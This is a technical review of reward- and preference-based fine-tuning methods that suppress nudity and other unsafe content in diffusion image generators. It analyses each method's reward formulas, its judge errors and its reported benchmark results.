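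This method uses reinforcement learning for safety, but it trains a separate agent rather than fine-tuning the diffusion model. Anyone who holds the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 can leave the agent out, as they could a filter, and will get the original model's 41 percent. The resistance to interference is also less useful than it seems, since a person who can alter a half-finished image usually controls the generation program and could switch the agent off. DDPO, DPOK and GRPO instead use the reward to update the denoiser's own weights, or a LoRA that the developer can merge into them.

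## How the reward separates safe from unsafe images

A reward for following the prompt encourages unsafe images whenever the prompt asks for them. If a prompt describes a nude figure and the denoiser produces one nude picture and one clothed picture, the nude one matches the prompt better and gets the higher CLIP score, so the policy gradient makes the denoising path that led to it more probable. A reward that penalizes only nudity has a different problem, because it gives the maximum score to any image without nudity, even a grey square.

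Training only on harmless prompts avoids the conflict, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the model may then behave poorly on unsafe prompts because its training never covered them. Three published designs, all dealing mainly with nudity, keep the unsafe prompts and change how a program scores the images.

### A nudity penalty added to the prompt score

The oldest of them, *ShieldDiff* (2024), puts both measurements into one reward. NudeNet examines each picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the program multiplies the detector's confidence for each exposed body part by a weight that reflects how explicit that part is. It combines the result with the CLIP score. In outline:

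$$r(x_0,c)=\text{CLIP}(x_0,c)-\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x_0)$$

Here $s_k$ is the confidence that body part $k$ is exposed and $w_k$ is its weight. DDPO then updates the LoRA weights. Without the CLIP term, the model lost some image quality and followed prompts less well.

Because the reward adds the two terms, a higher CLIP score can outweigh the nudity penalty. If the nude picture has a CLIP score of 0.30 and the clothed one 0.25, the clothed picture gets the higher reward only when the nudity penalty exceeds 0.05. If NudeNet fails to flag an explicit picture, the picture gets no penalty, and matching an explicit prompt then raises its reward.

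On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, NudeNet found no exposed body parts in 97.8 percent of the tuned model's images. Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting reached 97.1 percent, and SafeGen, a 2024 method that trains the model to blur sexual images, reached 83.3 percent. *ShieldDiff* gives no such figure for the untuned model, so the gain from training is unclear. The tuned model's advantage over Safe Latent Diffusion is mostly that its images match their prompts better. On the same prompts, the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 26.05 for the tuned model, 22.64 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 27.28 for the untuned model. In a test that used an automated search to find prompts that defeat each method, NudeNet flagged 3.3 percent of the tuned model's images, 6.8 percent of Safe Latent Diffusion's and 18.7 percent of SafeGen's.

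These results date from July 2024 and concern a 2022 model. Later designs replace the detector, the prompt in the CLIP term, or both.

### Moving the prompt towards safety before scoring

In May 2026, Kumar and colleagues proposed SafeDiffusion-R1, a method whose reward needs no nudity detector. The method changes the text it compares each image with. It converts images and text into vectors of length one using HPSv2, a CLIP-type model adapted to predict which images people prefer.

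The first step is to define a direction that stands for safety. The team wrote five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". The program averages the vectors of each set, subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, and scales the result to length one:

$$v=\frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\|}$$

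This happens once, before training. For each prompt, the program then computes $z_T\cdot v$, the similarity between the prompt's vector and the safe direction. A negative value marks the prompt as unsafe, and the program shifts its vector:

$$z_T'=\frac{z_T+\lambda v}{\|z_T+\lambda v\|},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

Finally, it scores the picture, whose vector is $z_I$, against the shifted prompt if the prompt was unsafe and against the original otherwise:

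$$r=\begin{cases} z_I\cdot z_T' & \text{if } z_T\cdot v<0\\ z_I\cdot z_T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The denoiser still receives the user's original prompt. Only the scoring changes, so the model learns to respond to an unsafe request with a picture that fits a safer version of that request. GRPO updates the model using 16 pictures per prompt.

If an unsafe prompt has a similarity of −0.2 with the safe direction, the shift raises it to about 0.29. The shifted vector still has a similarity of 0.88 with the original, so most of the prompt's meaning survives. Expanding the reward shows what the shift does to the score:

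$$z_I\cdot z_T'=\frac{z_I\cdot z_T+\lambda\,(z_I\cdot v)}{\|z_T+\lambda v\|}$$

The first term is the ordinary prompt score, and the second measures how far the image lies in the safe direction. The denominator is the same for every image from one prompt, so it has almost no effect when GRPO compares them. For an unsafe prompt, shifting the text therefore has the same effect as adding a safety score with a weight of 0.5. *ShieldDiff* uses the same kind of sum, but with a detector instead of a direction derived from eight phrases.

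The reward also still trades safety against prompt match. Suppose a nude picture scores 0.30 for prompt match and −0.10 for safety, while a clothed one scores 0.27 and 0.05. With the safety score weighted by 0.5, the totals are 0.25 and 0.295, so the clothed picture gets the higher reward. If its prompt score were 0.22, its total would fall to 0.245 and the nude picture would rank higher. Because the safety score is graded, GRPO can rank pictures even when all of them are unsafe.

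The paper describes the rule in two incompatible ways. The formula above shifts only unsafe prompts, whereas the step-by-step algorithm shifts every prompt. With the formula, an innocently worded prompt could count as safe and not be shifted towards safety even if its images contain nudity, as they did for the two-word phrase about Japan. The algorithm does shift such prompts, but it also shifts harmless ones, such as requests for a bicycle or a bowl of fruit.

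When Kumar and colleagues tried a larger and more varied set of safe phrases, GenEval accuracy fell to 10.8 percent. Their final method uses the short lists.

### Why negating the prompt score fails

A simpler reward reverses the sign of the CLIP score on unsafe prompts, so that images get a higher reward the less they match the prompt. Kumar and colleagues compared this with their own reward and with several versions of SafeCLIP, which rewards images that match harmless prompts and penalises those that match unsafe ones. The unsafe score in the table is the average NudeNet score on nudity prompts.

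| Reward | Harmless prompts | Unsafe prompts | CLIP score | FID | Mean unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | – | 27.07 | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| SafeCLIP | 2,000 | 1,900 | 28.41 | 91.84 | 0.700 |
| SafeCLIP | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.76 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| SafeCLIP | 100,000 | 1,900 | 28.23 | 93.27 | 0.816 |
| SafeCLIP with LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.44 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
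| Negated CLIP score | – | 1,500 | 23.31 | 167.49 | 0.018 |
| Shifted prompt | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.74 | 98.52 | 0.002 |

Negating the score nearly eliminates nudity but ruins the images. Most images that fail to match an explicit prompt are meaningless, so the model drifts towards blurred, structureless images that match no prompt, safe or unsafe. The shifted prompt gives training a definite target and achieves an even lower unsafe score, while FID rises only from 90.91 to 98.52.

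But this comparison changes two things, because the run with the negated score also had no harmless prompts, and their absence may have caused some of the damage. SafeCLIP with 7,000 harmless prompts is a fairer comparison, since it used the same number of prompts of each kind as the shifted-prompt run. FID and CLIP score are almost identical in the two runs, while the unsafe score is 0.246 in one and 0.002 in the other. That difference is good evidence for the effect of the reward itself, although the table doesn't report variation between runs.

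The SafeCLIP rows are harder to explain. Unsafe prompts made up less than 2 percent of the largest set, which could account for its poor result, but the run on the smallest set also did badly, even though almost half of its prompts were unsafe.

The version with the LLaVA penalty subtracts a fixed amount, such as 5, from the reward when LLaVA judges that a picture matches an unsafe description. Kumar and colleagues attribute this version's worse FID to the penalty being abrupt and non-differentiable. Non-differentiability is a doubtful explanation, because policy gradients never differentiate the reward. The size of the penalty is a more likely cause. If four pictures from one prompt score 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and −5, their advantages are about 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and −1.73. Training then steers the model away from the fourth picture but barely distinguishes among the other three.

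### The variant with the fewest nudity detections

Kumar and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts on the full I2P set. It detected 646 for the original model, 31 for their main version, and 15 for a variant without the safe phrases. These totals include feet, bellies and armpits, which few people would call unsafe. The table lists these separately from the more explicit parts and adds three erasure methods for comparison: RECE, AdvUnlearn (trained against adversarial prompts) and SAeUron (which suppresses selected internal features).

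| Model | All detections | Breasts, buttocks, genitalia | Feet, bellies, armpits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 342 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | 48 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Kumar and colleagues, main version | 31 | 4 | 27 |
| Kumar and colleagues, without safe phrases | 15 | 3 | 12 |

The variant halves the total number of detections, mostly because its images show fewer feet, bellies and armpits. For explicit parts, the two versions differ by one detection, and AdvUnlearn does slightly better than either. The reward methods are among the best on this test, but the ranking of the top methods depends on whether non-explicit parts such as bare feet are counted.

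The paper's abstract reports 15 nudity detections and an inappropriate rate of 18.07 percent as results of one method, but the two figures come from different versions. The version with 15 detections has an inappropriate rate of 33.43 percent, and the one with the 18.07 percent rate has 31 detections. The original model's inappropriate rate was 48.9 percent, so the version with the fewest nudity detections removes less than a third of the wider range of inappropriate images that Q16 detects.

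The variant's weaker result may come from dropping the safe phrases, which removes every reference to violence from the reward. The unsafe phrases mention only sexual content, while the safe ones include "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". Kumar and colleagues instead attribute the result to an overly restrictive reward. The safe phrases also weaken the claim that the main version generalises to other harms after training on nudity. Its training prompts concerned nudity, but its reward also included references to violence, gore and weapons.

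### Alternating between erasure and preservation

*FlowErase-RL* (2026), also from May, applies GRPO to FLUX.1 Schnell, a flow matching model. It resolves the conflict by rewriting the prompt in words. For every training prompt that mentions nudity, a language model writes the closest version without it. The denoiser receives the original prompt, and the program compares the picture with the clean version, $c_{\text{safe}}$. A separate classifier, NSFW-Detection-DL, gives the picture a "neutral" score $N$ and a "sensitive" score $S$. The erasure reward is

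$$r_{\text{erase}}=N-2S+\text{CLIP}(x_0,c_{\text{safe}})$$

A picture with $N=0.9$, $S=0.1$ and a CLIP similarity of 0.30 gets a reward of 1.0, while one with $N=0.1$, $S=0.9$ and a similarity of 0.25 gets −1.45. When a group contains both safe and unsafe pictures, the classifier scores account for most of the difference in reward. Once all the pictures are about equally safe, the CLIP term determines which gets the highest reward, and it no longer favours nudity because the clean prompt doesn't mention any.

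A second reward protects unrelated content. For harmless prompts, the program compares the new picture with the prompt and with a stored reference picture $x_r$:

$$r_{\text{keep}}=\text{CLIP}(x_0,c)-0.5\,\big(1-\cos(x_0,x_r)\big)$$

The cosine compares the CLIP vectors of the two pictures. Each batch of training images uses one of the two rewards. The program picks the preservation reward with probability $q_t$ and the erasure reward otherwise, and it adjusts $q_t$ after every epoch (training round). First it updates a running average of the erasure reward, where $\bar r_t$ is the average in the current epoch:

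$$\hat r_t=0.9\,\hat r_{t-1}+0.1\,\bar r_t$$

It then applies the switching rule:

$$q_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\min(q_t+0.05,\ q_{\max}) & \text{if } \hat r_t\ge 0.7\\ \max(q_t-0.05,\ q_{\min}) & \text{if } \hat r_t<0.4\\ q_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The running average changes slowly, which keeps one unusually high-scoring epoch from changing the mix of batches. For example, if the running average is 0.66 and the next epoch averages 1.0, the new value is 0.694, just too low for a change. Another epoch at 1.0 raises it to about 0.72, and the share of preservation batches rises by 5 percentage points. If the running average later falls below 0.4, the share goes down again.

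Fixed sums of rewards had worked badly for objects, where the erasure reward consists of the CLIP term alone. Adding a second CLIP term for the original prompt preserved little and badly weakened erasure, as one would expect, because the added term rewards drawing the object that training should remove. In a test on gas pumps, GRPO drew the object at 88.8 percent of the original rate without the alternation and at 0 percent with it. This test covered one object, and there was no equivalent test for nudity, where the erasure reward already worked fairly well without the second path.

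The nudity results for FLUX.1 Schnell appear below. EraseAnything is a 2025 erasure method for FLUX, and DVE is a 2026 method that corrects the velocity during generation. FID and CLIP score are measured on 30,000 harmless captions.

| Method | Detections on I2P | Breasts, buttocks, genitalia | Attack success rate on I2P (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 602 | 213 | – | 21.98 | 31.33 |
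| ESD | 419 | 142 | 69.60 | 21.60 | 31.06 |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 108 | 59.80 | 23.23 | 30.77 |
| DVE | 201 | 53 | 33.39 | 23.89 | 30.16 |
| *FlowErase-RL* | 53 | 28 | 8.80 | 21.27 | 32.57 |

The attack success rate of 8.80 percent is much lower than DVE's 33.39 percent, the best rate among the competing methods. The name is misleading because I2P contains no adversarial attacks. The rate is the number of detected body parts divided by the original model's number, 53 out of 602. If only explicit parts count, the rates are about 13 and 25 percent, a smaller lead. Detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11, although the total fell. These numbers are small and some detections could be false alarms, but a reward that treats nudity as a single quantity would not reveal such a shift.

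The rates ranged from 2.51 to 14.76 percent on six adversarial prompt sets. The average over these sets and I2P was 8.73 percent, compared with 27.97 percent for DVE. EraseAnything did better on one version of Ring-A-Bell, with 6.70 percent compared with 8.73 percent.

The CLIP score in the table was better than the original model's. But training rewards CLIP similarity directly, partly on prompts from the same collection of captions, so the gain is weaker evidence of better pictures than the slight improvement in FID. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut detections from 743 to 29 but raised FID from 34.86 to 56.38 and lowered the CLIP score from 33.11 to 28.35. *FlowErase-RL* suggests that this smaller model is easier to damage. The starting count of 743 differs from the 646 that Kumar and colleagues report for the same model, prompts and detector, so the two papers' counts aren't directly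 comparable.

The same procedure erased ten everyday objects, one at a time. On average, the removed object appeared at 0.77 percent of its original rate, while the other nine kept 98.1 percent of theirs. In removing Van Gogh's style, the procedure tied with ESD, with 4 percent of test images still recognised as his. Removing several objects at once had larger side effects. With five objects erased, the remaining ones kept only 71.3 percent of their original rate, and with ten erased, FID (lower is better) reached 75.07. A developer who wants to suppress many kinds of unsafe content could see similar side effects. The paper gives no error bars and acknowledges long training times and reduced variety among the generated images.

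### When the judge is wrong

A judge can flag a safe image as unsafe or miss an unsafe one, and the effect of each error depends on whether the judge is used for training or testing. False alarms during testing make a method look worse than it is. If the judge misses an unsafe image during training, that image gets a high reward, and training makes similar images more common. If the same judge is also used for testing, it will probably miss those images again.

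*ShieldDiff* is exposed to this problem because it uses NudeNet for both the reward and the reported safety figures. The paper shows that the pictures NudeNet flagged after the automated attack contained no nudity, which is evidence of false alarms. The more serious risk is that NudeNet may have missed nudity in the pictures it didn't flag.

The two newer methods use different models for training and testing. *FlowErase-RL* trains with NSFW-Detection-DL and tests with NudeNet. Kumar and colleagues train with HPSv2 and test with NudeNet and Q16. For Kumar and colleagues, NudeNet is the more independent test. According to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Q16 turns an image into a CLIP vector and compares it with stored vectors for safe and unsafe content. The shifted-prompt reward works in much the same way with a related model, so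 Q16 could also misclassify an image that the reward scores wrongly. Q16 was a more independent test for Han and Lee, whose agent trained on other detectors, than for Kumar and colleagues.

NudeNet raises many false alarms on images from models that no longer draw nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) lists armour, male torsos, clothed people, puppets and abstract textures among the causes. *TEA* (2026), which suppresses concepts by retraining the text encoder, also found false alarms with FLUX.1-dev and rechecked the same images with LLaVA-Guard. On two adversarial sets, LLaVA-Guard rated 11.50 and 20.66 percent of the original model's images as sexually unsafe, and well below 1 percent after the retraining. NudeNet may therefore overstate how much nudity remains after safety training.

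Researchers also use different detector settings. NudeNet flags a body part when its confidence passes a threshold. *VisualErase* sets this threshold to 0.45 in one test, Kumar and colleagues use 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. *SHIFT* (2026) counts an I2P image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts, including feet and armpits.

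A stricter rule for flagging images as explicit can reduce false alarms but miss more explicit images. *VisualErase* combines LLaVA-Guard's answers to two questions with NudeNet's confidence score. On 83 labelled pictures, this rule raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. It is therefore reasonable for comparing methods but risky as a reward, since training could teach the model to produce explicit images that the rule misses.

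Alam and colleagues compared the combined output of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard with human labels. Three annotators labelled 250 images from five categories (nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood), and the majority label was used. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged; a perfect score is 1. F1 averaged 0.87 across categories, ranging from 0.82 for violence to 0.90 for brutality. The two tools together flagged 10 percent of the safe images and missed 11 percent of the unsafe ones.

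These errors matter most when few pictures are unsafe. If a share $p$ of the pictures is truly unsafe, this judge reports

$$m=0.89\,p+0.10\,(1-p)$$

The judge would still label 10 percent of a perfectly safe model's pictures unsafe. If it reported 49 percent unsafe before training and 18 percent afterwards, the true rates would be about 49 and 10 percent, so the improvement would be larger than it looked. The error rates also depend on the pictures. In *ShieldDiff*, NudeNet alone flagged only 2.2 percent of the tuned model's pictures, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged 10 percent of the safe ones. With 250 pictures divided among five categories, the estimate for each category is only rough.

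For nudity, judges' rankings of methods seem more reliable than the rates they report. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five people labelled 2,000 pictures from each of ten methods (100 prompts with 20 seeds each). Their labels supported the automated finding that the proposed training led to less nudity than the alternatives. Kumar and colleagues report no similar check of their pictures, and neither does *FlowErase-RL*.

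Safety classifiers detect some harms less accurately than others. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 labelled images, some real and some generated. Average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. NudeNet, which was trained on real photographs, did worse on generated images. It was also among the classifiers most easily fooled by small deliberate changes to an image. This is worrying in a classifier used as a reward, though reinforcement learning won't necessarily find the same changes.

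Alam and colleagues cite this study as their reason for replacing Q16 with LLaVA-Guard. Q16 was also trained on real photographs, and it classifies pictures as morally positive or negative, which is much broader than detecting nudity. The inappropriate rates of 18.07 and 33.43 percent both come from Q16, so they are less certain than the nudity counts. Human labels have limits too. The annotators in Qu and colleagues' study sorted pictures into safe, unsafe and unclear, and they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

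## Learning from pairs of safe and unsafe images

Policy-gradient training needs a judge to score new images in every round, whereas Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) usually learns from pairs of images made in advance. In safety training, the preferred image in each pair is the safe one. Training on these pairs is much like the denoiser's original training on noised images. Rafailov and colleagues devised DPO for language models in 2023, and Wallace and colleagues then adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO.

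### From a reward to denoising errors

The derivation starts from the goal that DPOK also pursues, a high average reward with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. If training could reach any distribution of images at all, the best one would be

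$$p^*(x_0|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_0,c)/\beta\big)$$

This is the reference model with each image's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $p^*$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

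Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x_0,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

So the reward and the ideal model contain the same information, and a developer doesn't have to learn the reward first. DPO uses the tuned model's own log-ratio as the reward and adjusts the model until this implied reward agrees with the pairs. Agreement is measured with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that one item beats another:

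$$P(x^+\succ x^-\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

$Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, which both images share, and it cancels in the subtraction. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed preference:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+|c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-|c)}\right)\right]$$

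The derivation ends here for a language model, which can compute the probability of a text exactly. A diffusion model can't compute the exact probability of an image, because $p_\theta(x_0|c)$ sums over countless denoising paths. Wallace and colleagues therefore define the reward and the penalty on whole paths. The log-ratio of an image then becomes a sum over its denoising steps, averaged over the paths that could have led to it.

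That average still can't be computed in practice, because there is no practical way to sample the paths the tuned model would have taken to a particular image. Diffusion-DPO instead uses paths from the forward process, which adds noise to the finished image. This approximation is accurate only to the extent that the model's denoising reverses the noising.

Computing the loss even once would also require every step of a path. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex (it curves upwards), and Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO uses this inequality to get an upper bound on the loss over whole paths. The program can then pick one step at random for each pair and average over many pairs.

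Each step is a Gaussian draw with the same spread in both models, so the log-ratio at a step reduces to a difference of squared distances, and these are proportional to the errors in estimating the noise. For each image, let

$$\Delta_\theta(x_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the tuned denoiser handles the image better than the reference model does. The final loss is

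$$L_{\text{Diff-DPO}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x_t^+)-\Delta_\theta(x_t^-)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\beta$ includes the number of steps and other constants, so it is typically in the hundreds or thousands. Below, "the scale" means $\beta$.

Other versions make the approximation at a different point. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), D3PO takes the noisy images from the model's own generation process rather than from the forward process. This removes the substitution, but training then requires running the generator to obtain the data.

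### A loss that measures only the gap

Suppose the scale is 500 and the denoiser starts with an error of 0.100 on both images of a pair. Both values of $\Delta$ are zero, so $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is 0.693. Training then lowers the error on the safe image to 0.098 and raises the error on the unsafe image to 0.104. The values of $\Delta$ are −0.002 and 0.004, their difference is −0.006, and multiplying by −500 gives 3. Since $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.953, the loss falls to about 0.049.

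| State of the denoiser | Error on safe image | Error on unsafe image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.693 |
| Better at the safe image | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.049 |
| Worse at both | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.049 |

In the last row, the denoiser has also become worse at denoising the safe image, but the loss is the same because the difference is again −0.006. The loss falls as the gap between the two errors widens, regardless of how large the errors are.

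The last row is a realistic outcome. Long training has already brought the error on ordinary images close to the lowest value the network can reach, so the error on the safe image can fall only a little further, while the error on the unsafe image can rise without limit. The two images are also similar and processed by the same weights, so changes that worsen the estimate for one tend to worsen it for the other.

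A model that has become worse at both images is less likely to draw either, but the loss does not determine what it draws instead. It could draw another harmless picture, a smear, or a different unsafe picture. The negated CLIP score in the previous section has the same weakness.

The derivation began with a penalty on drift, but in the final loss this penalty appears only as the scale. To bring the loss down to 0.049, the gap must reach 0.03 at a scale of 100, 0.006 at 500 and 0.0015 at 2,000. A larger scale therefore lets training settle after a smaller change, but it doesn't limit how far both errors can rise together. The loss also doesn't cover images outside the pairs. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that suppression through preferences alone does not constrain the model on other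 content and can cause unwanted changes to images. A developer who watches only the loss would miss both problems, so it makes sense to record the two errors separately.

### One concept and a term against drift

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) introduced DUO, an early safety method built on this loss. Earlier concept erasure methods teach a model to ignore harmful prompts, and an attacker can get round them by finding other words for the same image. To address this weakness, DUO trains on the images themselves.

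The safe image in each pair is an edited copy of the unsafe one. Park and colleagues make it with SDEdit, an editing method that adds an intermediate amount of noise to a picture and then denoises it with a different prompt. Layout survives more noise than detail does, so the edited image keeps the pose and background while the new prompt determines the rest. Too little noise leaves the unsafe content in place, and too much produces an unrelated picture.

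Training only against an unsafe image would penalise everything in it, including the room, the light and the face. If the preferred image is a closely matched copy with the unsafe content edited out, changes that affect both images alike cancel out in the comparison, and the loss mostly targets the unsafe content. But this cancellation also means that the loss doesn't detect damage to the parts the images share, as in the last row of the table above.

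DUO therefore adds a term that penalises the tuned denoiser when its output departs from the original model's. In outline:

$$L=L_{\text{Diff-DPO}}+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Unlike the preference loss, this term penalizes drift even when the gap between the two errors stays the same. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much suppression the developer gives up for stability.

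Park and colleagues tried scales from 100 to 2,000 and recommend 500, among other values. They found 64 pairs sufficient. In July 2024 they reported that the tuned model withstood several of the strongest attacks published by then, without significantly worse FID or CLIP scores on unrelated prompts. These results are for an older generation of models. In October 2026 Patel and colleagues still described DUO as robust on conventional diffusion models, but found that losses of this type work poorly on newer, faster ones.

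### Pairs for 723 concepts

DUO removes a concept using a few dozen matched images. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to suppress hundreds of concepts at once, which requires thousands of image pairs, too many to make by hand. They first released the method as SafetyDPO, and the paper appeared at ICCV 2025.

The CoProV2 dataset started with 723 harmful concepts, each a keyword or short phrase, in the same seven categories that I2P uses. For each concept, a language model wrote short captions describing a harmful scene, then rewrote each caption to remove the harmful content while changing as little else as possible. A caption about a street riot might become one about a street festival. The image model to be tuned then generated an image from each caption. The dataset has 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

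The procedure always labels the picture from the rewritten prompt as the better one, without a check by a person or a detector. Training therefore has no reward model to exploit, and NudeNet and Q16 remain independent tests. However, some labels are wrong. On the harmful test prompts, the detectors flagged only 51 percent of the untuned model's pictures. If the training pairs are similar, about half of the rejected pictures may be harmless, and training on those pairs teaches the model to avoid whatever distinguishes one harmless picture from another.

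The edits may also be larger than intended, because AlignGuard instructs the language model to write a very positive sentence and allows it to state the opposite of the original. DUO uses SDEdit to give its two pictures a shared layout, whereas AlignGuard relies on similar captions to produce similar pictures.

### Why AlignGuard uses the loss twice

Let $x^S$ and $x^U$ be the safe and unsafe pictures, and $p^S$ and $p^U$ their prompts. AlignGuard adds two Diffusion-DPO losses that differ only in the prompt given to the denoiser:

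$$L=\underbrace{L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^U)}_{\text{unsafe prompt}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^S)}_{\text{safe prompt}}$$

The first loss trains the model to respond to an unsafe prompt with the safe image. Used alone, it could teach the model to disregard prompts in general, because the preferred image in every example contradicts the prompt. In the second loss, the preferred image is the one the prompt describes, so the model is also trained to follow prompts.

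Liu and colleagues tested this choice on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also tested two alternatives for the preferred picture that imitate a chatbot's refusal, a plain black picture and the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top. The table shows the share of pictures the detectors flagged on the CoProV2 test prompts, and the FID and CLIP scores on 3,000 captions of ordinary photographs.

| Preferred picture | Flagged (%) | FID | CLIP score |
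|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black picture | 21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign | 16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe picture, first loss only | 16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Paired safe picture, both losses | 7 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

In the paper's table, adding the second loss improved all three measures, although the text reports a better FID and CLIP score without it. The improvement in safety is less expected, since the second loss never involves an unsafe prompt. It possibly occurs because the second loss doubles the number of comparisons in which the unsafe picture loses. The second loss is still a preference loss and, unlike DUO's extra term, does not measure drift directly.

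The black picture did worst, which fits the argument about matched pairs. It shares nothing with the unsafe picture, so the comparison can't isolate the unsafe part. The warning sign preserved image quality slightly better than the paired picture did, but it left more than twice as many pictures flagged.

### One expert per category

A model trained on all the concepts together performed worse than Liu and colleagues had hoped. They suspect the task is hard because the same object can be safe or unsafe depending on context, such as a knife in a kitchen or one held against a person. They therefore trained a separate LoRA, which they call an expert, for each of the seven categories.

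The experts overlapped heavily. Every expert reduced the number of flagged pictures in every category, and the hate expert did better on sexual prompts (11 percent flagged) than the sexual-content expert (16 percent). Blood appears in pictures of both violence and self-harm, and some captions about hate contain sexual slurs, so the training pictures share features across categories.

Loading seven LoRAs at once can make them interfere with each other, and running them separately multiplies the cost of each picture. Liu and colleagues combine them into one with an algorithm they call Co-Merge, which treats each LoRA as a small network with numbered neurons:

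1. Draw 100 unsafe prompts from the training data, spread evenly over the categories.
2. Run each prompt with each expert in turn and record how strongly every neuron responds, ignoring the sign.
3. For each neuron number, count how often each expert gave the strongest response.
4. Copy that neuron into the merged LoRA from the expert with the highest count.

Suppose that at neuron 7, the violence expert responds most strongly on 45 prompts, the sexual content expert on 30, and the other experts on a combined 25. The merged LoRA then takes neuron 7 from the violence expert and discards the other experts' versions.

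| Method of combining | Flagged (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git Re-Basin | 30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task Vectors | 25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Model Soups | 14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| TIES | 9 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | 7 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Co-Merge gives the safest model. Model Soups, which averages the experts' weights, produces twice as many flagged pictures but stays closer to the original model in quality, so the claim that Co-Merge consistently outperforms the others holds only for safety. The number of prompts hardly matters, and with 10 instead of 100, 8 percent of pictures were flagged.

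The merged LoRA is also safer than any single expert in that expert's own category. On prompts about hate, for example, 6 percent of its pictures were flagged, compared with 11 percent for the hate expert. A single LoRA trained on all categories averaged about 20 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the merged LoRA's advantage to specialisation. Another possible explanation is that Co-Merge always picks the neuron with the strongest response, so the merged LoRA may change the model more than any one expert does. Their test of LoRA size is consistent with this. Raising the rank from 4 to 8 cut the flagged share from 7 to 3 percent but worsened FID from 70.96 to 73.42. Raising it to 16 did not improve safety further, and FID rose to 77.67.

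### How much the number of concepts means

Liu and colleagues say AlignGuard removes about seven times as many concepts as earlier methods. Their total of 723 is the number of keywords behind the training prompts, not the number of concepts individually confirmed to be gone. The comparison does show that older erasure methods fail at this scale. When the team gave UCE all 723 concepts, only 2 percent of its images were flagged. But a model that no longer draws anything recognisable will pass most safety tests, and UCE's FID had risen to 245.36 while its CLIP score had fallen to 3.06.

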